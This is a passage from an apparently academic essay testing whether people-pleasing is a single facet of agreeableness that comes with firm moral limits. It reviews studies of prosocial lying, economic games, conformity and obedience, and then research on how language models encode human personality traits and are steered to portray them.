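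The correlations with neuroticism probably also exaggerate the connection, because many of the statements describe distress. The Gudjonsson scale includes statements about being frightened of people in authority, and Braiker's quiz has some about feeling compelled to make others happy. An anxious person may agree with both without ever flattering anybody. Scores also changed considerably within a month in Kuang and colleagues' study, where the average for the 74 students in the most severe group fell from about 5 on the six-point scale to between 4.0 and 4.4. Still, the connection with neuroticism appears in several countries and with several questionnaires, while the connection with agreeableness is inconsistent.

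### Sparing someone pain

A prosocial lie is a lie told for someone else's benefit. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, tested whether compassion makes people tell more of them. In the first of their three studies, 396 American undergraduates read a weak essay, which they believed was by a student at another university, and rated it privately. They then read a short message from the writer, which described the death of a cousin for half of them and a trip to the grocery shop for the other half. They rated the essay again, this time believing the writer would see the rating. The researchers told them their feedback would help the writer improve the essay before entering it in a contest for a small prize, so honesty had a clear benefit.

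Both groups gave higher ratings when the writer would see them. The increase was 5.37 points out of 100 after the message about the death and 2.09 after the one about groceries. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of these increases gives the effect size d:

d = (5.37 − 2.09) / 8.8 = 0.37

If the increases follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random student from the compassion group would inflate the rating more than a random student from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The lies were also mild, since even the compassionate students gave the writer an average of only 30 out of 100.

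Lupoli and colleagues asked the students how important it had been to prevent emotional harm, and the compassion group rated this higher. But these answers accounted for only about 0.2 of the 3.3-point difference between the groups, leaving most of it unexplained. The students may not know why they raised their ratings, or some may have sincerely judged the essay less harshly after learning that the writer had just lost a cousin. The researchers checked that a better impression of the writer couldn't account for the effect, but they didn't ask the students whether they thought they were being dishonest. A second private rating after the message would have helped to separate sincere reassessment from lying.

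The second study looked at compassion as a lasting trait in 139 online workers. More compassionate people inflated their feedback more, with a rank correlation of 0.18, or about 3% of shared variation. Yet they also thought it more important to give honest feedback and help the writer improve. In the café case, you might sincerely believe that friends should be honest with one another and still find yourself calling the plan wonderful when she looks at you hopefully across the table.

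This kind of compassion needn't involve fear for oneself. The students in the first study had no reason to expect to meet the stranger they were dealing with, and the effect of compassion remained when the researchers controlled for the students' own distress and other emotions. Lupoli and colleagues didn't study friends, but they suspect the effect would be stronger between people who are close, because they feel more compassion for each other and often tell each other prosocial lies.

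People can also care about others so much that they neglect themselves, which the psychologists Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz call unmitigated communion. You might praise the café, lend your friend money you need for your own rent, and give up your weekends to paint the walls. The concept closely resembles the definition of people-pleasing that Kuang and colleagues adopt, which is putting other people's needs and desires before one's own. It describes how much people sacrifice but not why. One person might paint the walls out of sympathy and another because she feels worthless unless she is useful. Two of the statements that Kuang and colleagues removed concerned the second motive: having to give of oneself constantly to be worthy of love, and feeling like a bad person otherwise. Unmitigated communion is therefore better understood as an extreme that either fear or compassion can lead to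 than as a separate motive.

### Winning favour

Psychologists call it ingratiation when people flatter, agree or do favours to gain an advantage. In the café case, you praise the plan because you want the manager's job. The closest trait is sincerity, a facet of Honesty-Humility in the HEXACO model. People who score low on sincerity are willing to compliment others to get what they want. This is almost a description of ingratiation, so a low score may predict flattery without explaining it. Honesty-Humility tends to rise with HEXACO agreeableness, so people who flatter for gain are probably a little less agreeable than average.

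They are probably also less anxious than people who score high on Kuang and colleagues' questionnaire. Kuang and colleagues note that many people in China regard pleasing others as a social skill that wins support and helps a career. Someone who confidently pleases others for these reasons has no reason to feel compelled or lonely, and would score low on a scale made up of such feelings. An earlier Chinese questionnaire, by Ou and colleagues, had separate dimensions for compliments and pandering, kindness, empathy and feelings of inferiority, among others. But its six-dimension structure fitted people's answers poorly, so it gives little guidance on how pandering relates to the rest.

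The third study by Lupoli and colleagues compared deception for one's own gain with deception for someone else's. They first showed 432 students either pictures and a film of suffering people or something neutral. The students then saw squares full of dots, for one second each, and said whether more dots lay to the left or right of a diagonal line. Answering "right" earned ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not it was true. Some students earned the money for themselves and the others for a malaria charity.

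When the money went to the charity, compassion raised the share of plainly false answers from 57.7% to 63.6% (d = 0.28), and the effect remained after controlling for agreeableness and the other Big Five traits. When the money went to the students themselves, the share was 57.9% without compassion and 53.8% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The false answers in this study were not flattery, but if compassion simply made people readier to deceive, it should also have increased the false answers that earned the students money.

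In everyday life, kindness and self-interest are harder to separate, because kind lies can bring rewards. In the three studies in *Are liars ethical* (2014), people judged someone more moral for lying to help others. If you praise a friend's plan to put her savings into a café, purely out of kindness, she may like you more for it. But Lupoli and colleagues report earlier findings that a prosocial lie damages trust if the person deceived doesn't think it clearly served her better than the truth, and that explaining your good intentions may do little to repair the damage. If the café fails and your friend loses her savings, your praise will look like that kind of lie.

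### Tact, obedience and persuasion

Tact affects how and when a person gives an opinion, while people-pleasing changes the opinion itself or leaves out the part that matters. For example, a woman might ask a friend about her plan to open a café that can't cover its rent. A tactful friend might praise her cooking, wait until her sister has left the room, and then tell her about the rent, so that she learns what she needs to know with as little hurt as possible. A gentle answer is still people-pleasing if it leaves her believing that the plan is sound.

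Obedience requires someone with the authority to give orders. If your boss has invested in the café and tells you to write a favourable report on it, you may obey without caring whether he likes you. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment staged as a television game show, in which the host told participants to give another player increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the standard version, 81% of 32 participants obeyed to the end. When the host left early on and told participants to carry on alone, only two of seven (28%) did. The second group was very small, but the difference was statistically significant. A people-pleaser in the café conversation needs no such supervision, since your friend hasn't ordered you to say anything and would probably be appalled to learn that you felt you had to.

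The two tendencies overlap in people. Among the women Drake and Egan studied, unease with authority formed a factor separate from eagerness to please, but a statement about trying not to offend people in authority loaded on both. *Personal versus impersonal relationship compliance and their relationship with personality* (2008) found two factors in the answers of 1,461 Icelandic students, one for giving way in personal relationships and the other for impersonal ones. Both correlated with the Gudjonsson scale and with neuroticism. An anxious person may therefore yield to both friends and officials, but how someone treats a friend isn't enough to predict how they treat an official.

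People-pleasing means saying something you don't believe, so agreeing because you were persuaded doesn't count. If your friend shows you a signed catering contract that guarantees the rent, you are right to agree with her. If she convinces you with a bad argument, you have made an error of judgement, but you aren't people-pleasing. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* makes a similar distinction between compliance, in which a person consciously goes along with something, and suggestibility, which depends on what the person believes or remembers. One could find out whether you were persuaded or people-pleasing by listening to what you tell your partner that evening.

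Agreeable people may be more easily persuaded and more likely to conform. Bègue and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and conformity. They also cite an experiment in which a persuasive message influenced agreeable people more than others, whether its arguments were good or bad. If their quality made no difference, some of these people may have gone along with the speaker without being convinced.

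### Telling the motives apart

The motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. In the table, you believe throughout that the café plan is weak. A gain means something like a job, money or a favour. Keeping the friendship doesn't count as a gain, because the fear of losing it belongs to the first motive.

| Motive | What you tell her | If you are sure she will lose the money | If she can't trace the opinion to you | If you stand to gain nothing |
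|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding conflict or rejection | "Looks good to me", and you change the subject | You still avoid the subject, unless you fear her anger later more than an argument now | You tell her the truth | You still praise it |
| Sparing her pain | "You've put your heart into this, and it's lovely" | You warn her, provided you think of the loss as well as her immediate disappointment | You still praise it, because criticism from a stranger would hurt her too | You still praise it |
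| Gaining favour | "This is brilliant, and you'll need a good manager" | You still praise it, unless her loss would also cost you something | You have no reason to praise it, because you would get no credit | You have no reason to praise it |

These answers follow from the goal of each motive, and the experiments support only some of them. In principle, two changes are enough to separate the motives. If you still praise the plan in an anonymous note, you are probably trying to spare her pain. If anonymity makes you honest, you were either protecting yourself or seeking something, and you can tell which by removing the prospect of a job. People often have several motives at once, so the praise may become fainter without stopping.

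The essay study's comparison of private and shared ratings doesn't show how anonymity affects feedback. The writer never saw the private rating, so it couldn't cause a quarrel or hurt anyone, whereas anonymous feedback can still hurt the person who reads it. To separate fear of a quarrel from compassion, researchers would have to compare signed and unsigned feedback that the recipient reads in both cases.

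Compassion's effect is least certain in the column about the lost savings. Lupoli and colleagues suggest that compassion could make people more honest if the truth would bring much greater benefits than the lie, but they didn't test this. In their essay study, honesty offered a small benefit, and compassion still made people less honest. They think compassion may draw attention to visible distress and away from longer-term interests. If so, a compassionate friend may keep praising the café even with her savings at risk, because her disappointment would be immediate and the bankruptcy is a year away.

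### People-pleasing and the second premise

People-pleasing can come from high scores on some facets of agreeableness and a low score on another. The second premise of the personality hypothesis, that people-pleasing belongs to one facet and coexists with firm moral limits, is therefore wrong about the single facet. People who praise the café to avoid a clash are showing something like the NEO facet of compliance, mixed with a good deal of neuroticism, which lies outside agreeableness. Those who praise it to spare her pain are showing compassion, which in the NEO is closest to altruism and tender-mindedness. Those who praise it because they want the manager's job are low in straightforwardness.

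Narrowing the definition does not clearly save the premise. The hypothesis covers only keeping approval and avoiding a clash, which excludes lies told from compassion. But people also seek approval for what it can get them, so this definition still includes some ingratiation. Limiting it to fear would exclude ingratiation, but neuroticism would then explain at least as much of the behaviour as any facet of agreeableness.

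This also makes a single people-pleasing score hard to interpret. Suppose a questionnaire added up three equally variable and unrelated tendencies to please, one for each motive, and that these correlated with agreeableness at r₁, r₂ and r₃. The correlation between the total and agreeableness would be

r = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / √3

If compassion correlated with agreeableness at 0.3, ingratiation at −0.3 and fear not at all, the total of the three would have a correlation of zero with agreeableness. A researcher who had only the total could easily conclude that people-pleasing and agreeableness are unrelated, even though two of the three parts were related to the trait. These numbers are invented, and Kuang and colleagues' near-zero result probably owes more to the anxious content of their scale than to this kind of cancellation.

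Whether people who flatter also have a reason to refuse to do harm depends on why they flatter. Someone who praises a friend's café out of compassion has a reason not to help anyone swindle the friend. Someone who praises it out of fear has that reason only if she also cares about the friend, and she may give in to the swindler if she fears him more.

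## Whether agreeable people refuse to do harm

The second premise of the personality hypothesis also requires that people-pleasing coexist with firm moral limits. An ideal test would take people who habitually praise bad plans and ask them to help with something cruel. The nearest substitutes are experiments in which researchers measure agreeableness by questionnaire and observe how people share money, respond to unfairness by others, answer questions in front of a group, or give electric shocks on a host's instructions. Agreeable people mostly behave a little better than others when they decide for themselves. But when the host of a staged French game show told participants to keep shocking another player, more agreeable participants tended to give stronger shocks.

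Both results can be true, because people can be decent out of habit without having firm limits that hold even when refusing is awkward or risky. A man who has never cheated a customer may never have had a boss who told him to, and he might do it if one did.

### Sharing money and making up for unfairness

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. The players are anonymous strangers, so someone who keeps everything loses neither money nor reputation. The amount people give away therefore indicates how fairly they treat others when nothing forces them to.

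Two other games add a bystander, who watches one player divide money with another and can then spend their own money in response, gaining nothing in return. In the third-party punishment game, each point the bystander spends takes three points from the player who divided the money. In the third-party compensation game, each point the bystander spends gives the other player three.

Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, recruited 340 Americans online. Everyone played the dictator game with 10 points, worth 10 cents each. Half then played the punishment game as bystanders, and the other half played the compensation game as bystanders. Each bystander had 5 points and stated how many they would spend in response to each of six splits, from 10–0 to 5–5.

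As dictators, they gave away 34% of their points on average, and 28% of them gave nothing. When the player they were watching gave nothing, 51% of the bystanders in the punishment game paid to punish, and about 70% in the compensation game paid to help the victim. The correlations with personality were:

| Trait | Giving as dictator | Punishing the unfair player | Compensating the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
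| Politeness | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Honesty-Humility | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| HEXACO agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Only 170 people played each of the bystander games, so correlations below about 0.15 in the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

Politeness and compassion correlated with each other at 0.54, which means that some compassionate people may give money simply because they are also polite. A partial correlation removes this overlap by estimating how two scores go together among people who are equal on a third. If compassion correlates with giving at r₁, politeness with giving at r₂, and the two traits with each other at r₃, the partial correlation between compassion and giving is

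r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

With politeness held constant, the correlation between compassion and giving is (0.13 − 0.20 × 0.54) / √(0.96 × 0.71) = 0.03, the same figure that Zhao and colleagues report. Among equally polite people, then, the more compassionate ones gave hardly any more. With compassion held constant, politeness still has a correlation of about 0.16 with giving. For compensating the victim, the corresponding correlations are about 0.25 for compassion and −0.04 for politeness, assuming that the traits overlapped as much in that half of the sample as in the whole.

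Suppose three people own a shop together. These results suggest that politeness helps explain why one partner doesn't take more than her share from the till, and that compassion helps explain why another repays a customer whom the third has overcharged. A polite partner who isn't especially compassionate might see the customer lose money and do nothing, because she can behave correctly herself without stepping in.

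The finding about compensation is firmer than the one about giving. When Zhao and colleagues tested whether politeness predicted giving better than compassion did, they got a p-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.06 on a two-sided test. In their 2016 study of economic games, the two traits had almost the same simple correlations with giving. These were 0.17 for politeness and 0.19 for compassion among 304 people playing for imaginary money, and 0.17 for both among 256 playing for real money. Politeness predicted giving better only when the researchers analysed six games together and, in the first group, also controlled for gender. The second group may include some people from the 2017 study, since the fee and typical session length match.

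### Exploitation and retaliation

Politeness covers both giving way to people and not taking advantage of them, so its correlation with fair giving doesn't show which of the two is responsible. HEXACO separates them into agreeableness and Honesty-Humility. *It takes two* (Hilbig, Zettler and colleagues, 2013) equates Honesty-Humility with non-exploitation and HEXACO agreeableness with non-retaliation.

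The ultimatum game is a common test of retaliation. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a low offer costs the second player a little and punishes the first. According to Zhao and colleagues, people high in HEXACO agreeableness accept more unfair offers, while people high in Honesty-Humility give more in the dictator game, where nobody has wronged them and they could keep everything.

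Zhao and colleagues also had participants play the dictator game after learning that their partner had passed up an option that would have paid them $15 in the imaginary version. Honesty-Humility still predicted how much participants gave, with correlations of 0.26 in the first group and 0.31 in the second, but HEXACO agreeableness did not (−0.01 and 0.02). This is weak evidence against the idea that agreeable people retaliate less, because participants on average gave no less after the slight than without it, which left little retaliation for agreeableness to prevent.

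In the 2017 figures, polite people seem to share fairly because they are unwilling to exploit others, and their readiness to yield seems to add nothing. Politeness correlated with Honesty-Humility at 0.52. Controlling for Honesty-Humility instead of compassion reduces the correlation between politeness and giving from 0.20 to about 0.05, while the correlation between Honesty-Humility and giving is still about 0.23 after controlling for politeness. HEXACO agreeableness, which includes flexibility and patience, correlated with politeness almost as strongly (0.49) but with giving at only 0.01.

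In DeYoung and colleagues' model, deference and restraint both belong to politeness, so people who defer to their friends will also tend not to steal from them. That supports the second premise, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce deference without changing restraint. The HEXACO figures are more encouraging, since they suggest that the two go together in politeness largely because one questionnaire measures both.

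Honesty-Humility doesn't make people generous in every situation. In a game run by Zhao and colleagues, participants received $5 whatever they did and could give their partner anything from nothing to $10 at no cost to themselves. Honesty-Humility was unrelated to how much they gave. According to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, the trait predicts cooperation only when the temptation to act selfishly is strong, and people high in it hesitate longer before a selfish choice. A moral limit should work in roughly this way, making a difference only when someone has a reason to cross it.

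The effects are small, however. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 770 studies covering 51 traits and six economic games. Average correlations with cooperative or generous behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, and even the highest represents only 7% shared variation. The traits that predicted behaviour were most often those relevant to an opportunity to exploit someone. A smaller analysis with the same main title, by Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), combined 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations and found that agreeableness was positively related to prosocial behaviour. For the dictator game, *The effect of conversation on altruism* describes the results for agreeableness as inconsistent and Honesty-Humility as the better predictor.

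Keeping a few dimes from a stranger is also much less serious than poisoning one. "Joy-of-destruction" games come closer to deliberate harm, because players can reduce another person's payment without gaining anything. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which players did so in almost 40% of the decisions they could conceal. Unwillingness to exploit people may not prevent this, because the players gain nothing and presumably act out of spite or envy.

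### Whom agreeable people help

*Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation* suggests that agreeable people are selective about whom they help, which would make them harder for swindlers to exploit. Each of the 284 participants read 16 short biographies of people in need, which a program had assembled at random from sentences about hardships, habits and character. For each biography, participants could give any part of a dollar to a related charity, knowing that one of their 16 decisions would be carried out.

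Agreeable participants gave more on average, and their extra generosity was greatest toward the recipients whom the typical participant also favoured. This fitted the idea that agreeable people respond especially strongly to people whom most donors find deserving. The researchers had also considered that agreeable people might give more to everybody, or might overlook faults that put other donors off. They mention another study in which agreeable people judged openly antisocial behaviour more harshly than others did.

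A harsh judgement is some evidence of a moral limit, though disapproving of a stranger in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. The researchers also concede that agreeable participants may have donated partly to make a good impression, and that the link between agreeableness and donating might weaken or disappear if donations were completely anonymous.

They expected the effect to come mainly from trust, altruism and tender-mindedness, and found only modest support for this. Altruism and tender-mindedness had somewhat more consistent effects than the other facets, but straightforwardness, compliance and modesty had some effect too. The difference between compassion and politeness is therefore less clear here than in the bystander games, where compassion alone seemed to explain helping. That may be because the NEO facets don't separate the two very well.

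### Giving way to a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often contradicted what they saw in order to agree with a group. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated his experiment in Bern with 210 people and analysed the results for 202 of them. Each participant sat with five others who were secretly working for the researchers. The six took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and in six of the ten rounds the other five all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it 33% of the time. When they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%.

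The same participants then answered five yes-or-no political questions, each after hearing the others agree on an answer. When the group favored more power for trade unions, 72% of participants did too, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. Across the five questions, the group's answer shifted the participants' answers by 38 percentage points on average.

Agreeableness made no detectable difference to how often people gave in about the lines. Only openness did, and more open people conformed less. But Franzen and Mader measured each trait with two statements and warn that the measures may have been too crude. They measured need for approval with ten statements, and found that women who scored higher conformed slightly more, but men who scored higher did not.

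They also describe an experiment by Kosloff and colleagues, who asked 102 female students to publicly rate how funny some unfunny cartoons were. The more agreeable women conformed more. Calling a bad cartoon funny resembles praising a bad café plan more than misjudging a line does, so this result may be more relevant to flattery. It gives less support to the idea that flatterers are anxious, because the women who conformed most were low in neuroticism.

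None of this conformity hurt anyone, so it shows deference but is weak evidence about moral limits. People may hold out much longer against a group when they have a moral conviction, meaning a belief that something is right or wrong rather than a preference or a custom. A student who changes her answer about trade unions might still refuse to join her friends in tormenting a classmate. Franzen and Mader chose moderate, general questions that their participants had perhaps rarely thought about, and they leave open how people would respond when they held strong opinions.

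If conviction does protect people, the protection probably depends on the issue. Someone could have an unshakeable objection to cruelty but little objection to padding an insurance claim. Agreeableness scores would then be a poor guide to what people would refuse, because two equally agreeable people could have convictions about different things. A habitual people-pleaser could also have a few very firm limits and still be as eager to please elsewhere.

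### Obeying an order to hurt someone

About eight months after their game-show experiment, Bègue and colleagues had participants telephoned for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll. The 35 men and 31 women who answered had all taken part in versions of the show in which the host stayed on the stage. They described themselves using a checklist of 40 adjectives covering the Big Five, and the researchers compared their answers with the strongest shock each had been willing to give.

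That shock correlated with agreeableness at 0.26 and with conscientiousness at 0.34. It did not reliably correlate with extraversion, neuroticism or openness. Both correlations remained when the researchers analysed all five traits together, so agreeable people being more conscientious doesn't fully explain the result for agreeableness.

Bègue and colleagues attribute this to agreeable people's reluctance to upset others or violate norms. But participants risked upsetting someone either way, because the host wanted them to continue and the contestant was shouting for them to stop. A kind person had reason to side with the contestant, and a deferential person with the host, who was in the same studio and had explained the rules. The result makes sense if deference outweighed kindness in this setting, or if the most agreeable participants were mainly high in politeness.

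The adjective checklist gives a single score for agreeableness, so it can't show whether the polite participants obeyed and the compassionate ones resisted. The participants' politics are weak evidence that they did. Those who placed themselves further to the right gave stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.32), and politeness, unlike compassion, tends to go with conservatism. But conservatives and liberals differ in many other ways that could explain the correlation.

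The estimate for agreeableness is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.03 to 0.47. Most people in these versions of the show went to the end (53 of 69, calculated from the published percentages), so the correlation depends heavily on the 16 or so who stopped. Another weakness is that participants described their personalities after the show. Someone who has shocked a screaming man on a stage may then feel a need to describe herself as kind and responsible, which would produce the same correlations. The researchers think this unlikely because personality is fairly stable and so much time had passed.

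Personality also failed to predict compliance in another experiment that Bègue and colleagues describe. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) gave people an unethical request that they could obey, refuse or report. None of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. Together, the two experiments suggest that agreeableness doesn't make people much more likely to refuse a harmful order, though they don't establish that agreeable people are especially willing to do harm.

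The second premise is therefore too strong. Agreeable people are a little less likely than others to exploit someone on their own initiative, but they may be no more likely to refuse when the harm is someone else's idea. The evidence is thinnest on the case that matters most for people-pleasing, in which a friend with no authority asks for help with something wrong. Selfishness in a dictator game pleases nobody else, and participants in the game-show study were dealing with a host rather than a friend.

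### When limits hold and when they fail

Agreeableness is only one influence on whether people refuse, and often a weak one. Bègue and colleagues based their show on Stanley Milgram's original obedience experiments. They cite an estimate that changing the situation in those experiments had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40, slightly larger than the correlation they found for agreeableness.

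**Whether an authority vouches for the harm** is the factor with the clearest support. The host told hesitant participants that the production team was "taking all responsibility", and obedience fell sharply in the version where she left early. Only two of the seven people in that version obeyed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Her departure also ended both her reassurance and her pressure, so the experiment can't show which had kept people going.

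Another person's moral objection had much less effect. In one version, a production assistant ran onto the stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was immoral, which gave uneasy participants support for refusing. The host dismissed his objection and remained in charge, and 74% of the 19 participants still obeyed to the end, which isn't significantly different from the 81% in the standard version.

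**Whether the harm is explicit.** Explicit harm doesn't guarantee refusal when an authority approves of it. Most participants continued even though the labels on the shock machine went from "slight shocks" to "danger: severe shocks" and the contestant screamed and begged. How explicit the harm is may matter more when the pressure comes from equals. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, who asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two others had given wrong answers. Rewarding accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

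If moral judgements work similarly, raising the stakes should help a deferential person refuse when the wrong is obvious and make her rely even more on others when it is doubtful. She might refuse at once to help poison someone but still praise a friend's café plan, because the damage from the praise is uncertain and a year away. The analogy is speculative, and in other studies that Franzen and Mader cite, rewards increased conformity or eliminated it.

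People may find harm harder to refuse when it grows by small steps. Shocks on the game show rose by 20 volts at a time, from 20 to 460. Every participant in the personality study went to at least 100 volts, past the point where the contestant began to grunt in pain. A participant who has given 200 volts but refuses to give 220 needs a reason why the last shock was acceptable and the next one isn't. A people-pleaser could get into similar trouble by praising the café plan, then agreeing to repeat the praise to the bank, and then signing a false estimate of the café's income. Bègue and colleagues used the same steps in every version, though, so their results don't show how many people would have refused a demand to start at 460 volts.

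**Whether the victim is present.** In every version, the participants saw the contestant strapped to a chair before the door closed, and after that they could only hear him. Compassionate people would presumably be more likely to refuse if they could see the victim, particularly if Lupoli and colleagues are right that compassion directs attention to visible distress. But compassion doesn't require a visible victim. The compassionate bystanders in the 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues paid to help strangers they would never see, although nobody was urging them to do otherwise. The behaviour of a person who pleases others out of fear depends instead on whose displeasure she has to face. She fears the person asking her to do the harm, and also the victim if he is in the room.

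## Whether language models carry the human pattern of traits

The evidence so far is about people. To apply it to chat assistants, the personality hypothesis assumes that language models take over the human pattern of traits. This assumption can mean any of three things:

- Text records how human traits go together, and models learn this from it.
- A model can portray a character who has a trait to a chosen degree.
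- The same traits organise the assistant's own conduct, meaning how it answers when nobody has asked it to play a part.

Researchers have good evidence that language models encode which traits tend to occur together in people, and fair evidence that models can portray characters with those combinations, at least for broad traits. But the hypothesis is about whether the traits also occur together in how models themselves treat users, and the evidence on that is much weaker. A novelist, similarly, may know that timid people often flatter, and may write a timid flatterer convincingly, yet be blunt with her own friends.

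### What models learn from text

The Big Five came from the adjectives people use to describe one another. If writers often put "kind" beside "generous" and seldom beside "ruthless", a model that learns to predict words should pick up some of the same structure. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested this with DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in missing words. Each sentence they gave it began "Those close to me say I have a", then had two blanks, then one of 435 adjectives, then the word "personality".

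For each blank, the model computes 1,024 numbers that represent which words would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the numbers for the two blanks to represent the adjective. They could then correlate any two adjectives across the 1,024 numbers, much as psychologists correlate them across people, and extract the main dimensions in the usual way.

They compared these dimensions with the ones in 899 sets of ratings that people had given of themselves or of someone else. The measure was a congruence coefficient:

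c = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are an adjective's loadings on the model's dimension and on the human one, and a coefficient of 1 means that the two sets of loadings are perfectly proportional. The three largest dimensions had coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon adopt a guideline that counts values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, so only the largest dimension, which resembles agreeableness, qualifies. Combining eight differently worded sentences raised the coefficients to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81.

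Neuroticism and openness hardly appeared. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because people-pleasing is more consistently associated with neuroticism than with agreeableness. But DeBERTa is small and old by current standards, and a newer model may have learned more about anxious people.

The study doesn't reach the facets, but its loadings for individual adjectives come close. The five dimensions are uncorrelated, so one can multiply two adjectives' loadings on each dimension and add up the products to get the correlation that the dimensions imply:

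| Pair of adjectives | Implied correlation in DeBERTa |
|---|---|
| Kind and courteous | 0.74 |
| Kind and sincere | 0.71 |
| Kind and suggestible | 0.05 |
| Sincere and suggestible | 0.00 |
| Sincere and direct | 0.17 |
| Suggestible and direct | −0.33 |

Kindness, courtesy and sincerity are hard to tell apart here, while being easily led is almost unrelated to kindness or sincerity. Directness correlates only slightly with sincerity, which fits the distinction between candour and merely not deceiving people for gain. But these are single words, and suggestibility differs from the NEO facet of compliance because it concerns what a person believes. The published loadings also cover only the adjectives that mark some dimension most strongly, so the contrasts look sharper than they would for ordinary words.

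In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied a chat model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with 385 trait scales such as "cruel–kind". For each scale, they had the model play characters from each end of the scale in the same situations. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other to get a trait direction. Two directions that point the same way have a high correlation.

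Geng and colleagues took the human correlations from a website whose visitors had rated fictional characters on the same scales. Two scales correlate if characters who are high on one tend to be high on the other. The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, and across these pairs the model's correlations matched the human ones at 0.77. The figure was still 0.71 after they removed pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. The two largest dimensions in the model were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had long found in people's impressions of one another.

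Some of this match may come from the method. Geng and colleagues usually prompted the model with a character's name as well as a trait, choosing the characters whom people had rated highest or lowest. If the same villain stands for both cruelty and arrogance, the two directions will be similar partly because both come from prompts about that villain. On the 220 scales where a comparison was possible, leaving out the names lowered the match from 0.78 to 0.64, which is still substantial. The human ratings also reflect readers' impressions of characters, and real people may combine traits that stories keep apart, such as kindness and dishonesty.

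Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, came closest to recovering all of the Big Five. They gave Llama and Mixtral models a series of personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the story's author. Five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variation in the logarithms of these probabilities across stories and adjectives, and Suh and colleagues matched each dimension to a Big Five trait.

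That result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 wrote the stories from instructions that specified the author's Big Five traits, so they differed along five dimensions by design. The experiment shows that a model can detect those differences, but the experiment can't show that five dimensions would have emerged from stories by real people.

None of the three studies tests facets directly. A researcher could do so with Geng and colleagues' scales, some of which, such as "forgiving–vengeful", are close to a single facet. The researcher could group the scales that best match compliance, straightforwardness, modesty and altruism, and check whether the model's correlations among the groups resemble those in people. There is good evidence that models acquire broad human-like traits from text, but until someone runs this test, it will remain uncertain whether they also acquire the distinctions between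 facets.

### Portraying a character

The simplest way to give a model a personality is to describe one in the prompt. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. As the media tycoon Logan Roy, the model strongly agreed that it felt little concern for others, but as the gangster Tony Soprano it disagreed, citing his loyalty to family and friends. The characters' trait scores stayed within the range of human scores.

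Prompts give little control over how strongly the model expresses a trait. An alternative is steering, in which a researcher adds a trait direction to the model's activations while it is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. Changing the intensity requested in a plain prompt from medium to high raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's open-ended answers that expressed the intended emotion only from 74.6% to 77.5%. Raising the steering strength from 3 to 5 increased the share from 50.3% to 74.5%, though the writing became a little less fluent.

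Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied steering to the NEO facets in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*. They began with 15,000 short first-person sentences, 500 for each of the 30 facets. Half of each set expressed the facet, and the other half kept the situation but reversed the behaviour.

They then trained a classifier to identify which facet a sentence was about. It scored 78.4% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where guessing would score about 3%. Only 6.2% of its errors assigned a sentence to a facet of a different Big Five trait, compared with 83% (24 of the other 29 facets) if the errors had been random. The classifier was therefore better at distinguishing traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, than facets of the same trait. The hypothesis depends on distinguishing facets of the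 same trait, because compliance, straightforwardness and altruism all belong to agreeableness.

Tang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to steer the model with these facets. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. For each facet, they built a steering vector from the features that best separated the two halves of that facet's set of sentences. The model then chose the relevant vectors for each question.

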